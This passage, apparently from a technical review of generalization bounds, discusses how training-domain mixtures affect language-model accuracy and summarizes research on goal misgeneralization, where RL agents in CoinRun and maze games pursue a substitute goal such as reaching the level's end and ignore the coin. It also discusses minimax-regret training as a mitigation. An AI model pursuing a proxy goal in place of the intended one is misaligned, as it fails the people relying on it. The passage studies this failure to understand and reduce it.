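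Two domains can affect each other in opposite ways. Definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points relative to an average source, while multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2. The H-divergence cannot capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. Siboni and Rostami do not relate their results to the bounds. The results do not contradict the bounds, which limit the risk of a given hypothesis but do not predict which hypothesis training will find when the mixture changes. For example, dropping critiques led to a better model for multi-hop questions, even though it cannot bring the hull closer to them.

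Dropping a source in the study left room for more examples of each remaining type, so the benefit came partly from seeing more of the others. An automatic rule, with no human judges, scored the open answers by their similarity to answers written by GPT-5-mini. The effects estimated on the medical abstracts, which had about a tenth as many test questions, agreed only weakly with those on the neuroscience papers, so a company would have to repeat the measurement on its own data. The selected mixtures also scored an average of 2.4 points lower on the exercises that were not the target.

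### Agents that find the coin somewhere else

In the tests described so far, a model that fails on a new domain gives wrong answers. Agents in computer games can also fail by skilfully doing the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to a random place, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

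The goals "get the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward on every training level, as in the argument about two worlds with the same training data. In a maze experiment that shows the ambiguity more clearly, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training levels didn't determine whether colour or shape was the goal, so its preference for colour had to come from the learning method.

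"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also reports an experiment in which CoinRun agents were trained with the coin moved from the end of the level to a random place on some share of the levels. A *capability failure* means that the agent dies or gets stuck, which the paper measured on ordinary levels. *Goal misgeneralization* means that the agent reaches the end but misses the coin, which the paper measured on levels with a randomly placed coin. Moving the coin on only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. An agent that ignores the coin sometimes hits it by accident, so the paper calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin and used that as a baseline. Even agents trained with no moved coins missed the coin less often than this, so they did not ignore it completely.

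The pooled-share inequality can help interpret these results, although Langosco and colleagues do not use it. It limits the failure rate on moved-coin levels to the pooled failure rate divided by those levels' share of the training levels. At a share of 2%, it gives no limit if the agent fails on more than 2% of all levels for any reason, including dying. The improvement at 2% is therefore better than the inequality alone would suggest. At a share of zero, the inequality gives no limit, however well the agent does in training.

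Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a result of the same form. They scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and define regret as the shortfall from the best possible policy. If levels that distinguish the true goal from a substitute make up a share $\alpha\le\varepsilon$ of training, then some policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best training reward and still pursues the substitute everywhere, because failing on all the distinguishing levels lowers the training reward by at most $\alpha$. When $\alpha>\varepsilon$, the pooled-share inequality limits the regret of any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best to $\varepsilon/\alpha$ on the distinguishing levels. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, this limit is 0.1 at a share of 10%, but it rises to 1, the maximum possible regret, as the share falls to 1%.

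Their experiments show that the share an agent needs depends on the game, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not a general threshold. The experiments varied the share from 0.001% to 10% in three small maze games. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let an opponent choose the training levels on which the agent has the most regret. This is worst-source training with regret in place of risk. A policy that can see the whole level can in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture of the permitted levels. In the game where the cheese usually lies in a corner, this training succeeded with a share of 1%. Training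 with the most flexible opponent succeeded in all three games at every share tested above zero, when that opponent was given the exact regret on each level.

In practice, an opponent has to estimate the regret, and poor estimates can worsen results. In the most complex game, the flexible opponent with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. When the training levels included none of a particular kind, the opponent could help only if it could create that kind itself. The guarantee covers every mixture of the levels that the opponent can produce, but no other levels.

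Agents sometimes generalize beyond their training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later study that repeated the CoinRun experiment, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Coins never appeared in the other four fifths during training, so that target is outside the hull of the training domains, and no bound based only on source data predicts the agent's success. In the maze game of Langosco and colleagues, however, agents trained with the cheese anywhere in a region near one corner kept relying on location unless that region was quite large.

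### Trained behaviour in a new setting

For language models, Siboni and Rostami measure whether answers to a new type of question are correct. The same test design can measure whether a trained behaviour, such as admitting uncertainty, holds in a setting that training did not cover. If each lapse counts as a loss of 1 and each proper response as 0, the average loss is the rate of lapses, and the mixture identity holds for it as for any other risk.

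As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer trains a model to admit uncertainty in five settings, including medical questions and programming, and it fails to do so in at most 2% of conversations in each. Its failure rate is then at most 2% on any mixture of the five. This limit does not extend to legal questions if they were not among the five.

Withholding each of the five settings in turn would be a more demanding check, but it would test five models, each trained on four settings, rather than the final model. The developer could instead test the final model on five new settings drawn at random. If it passed on all five, it could still fail on up to 45% of settings, at 95% confidence. That limit would not apply if the settings were chosen for convenience.
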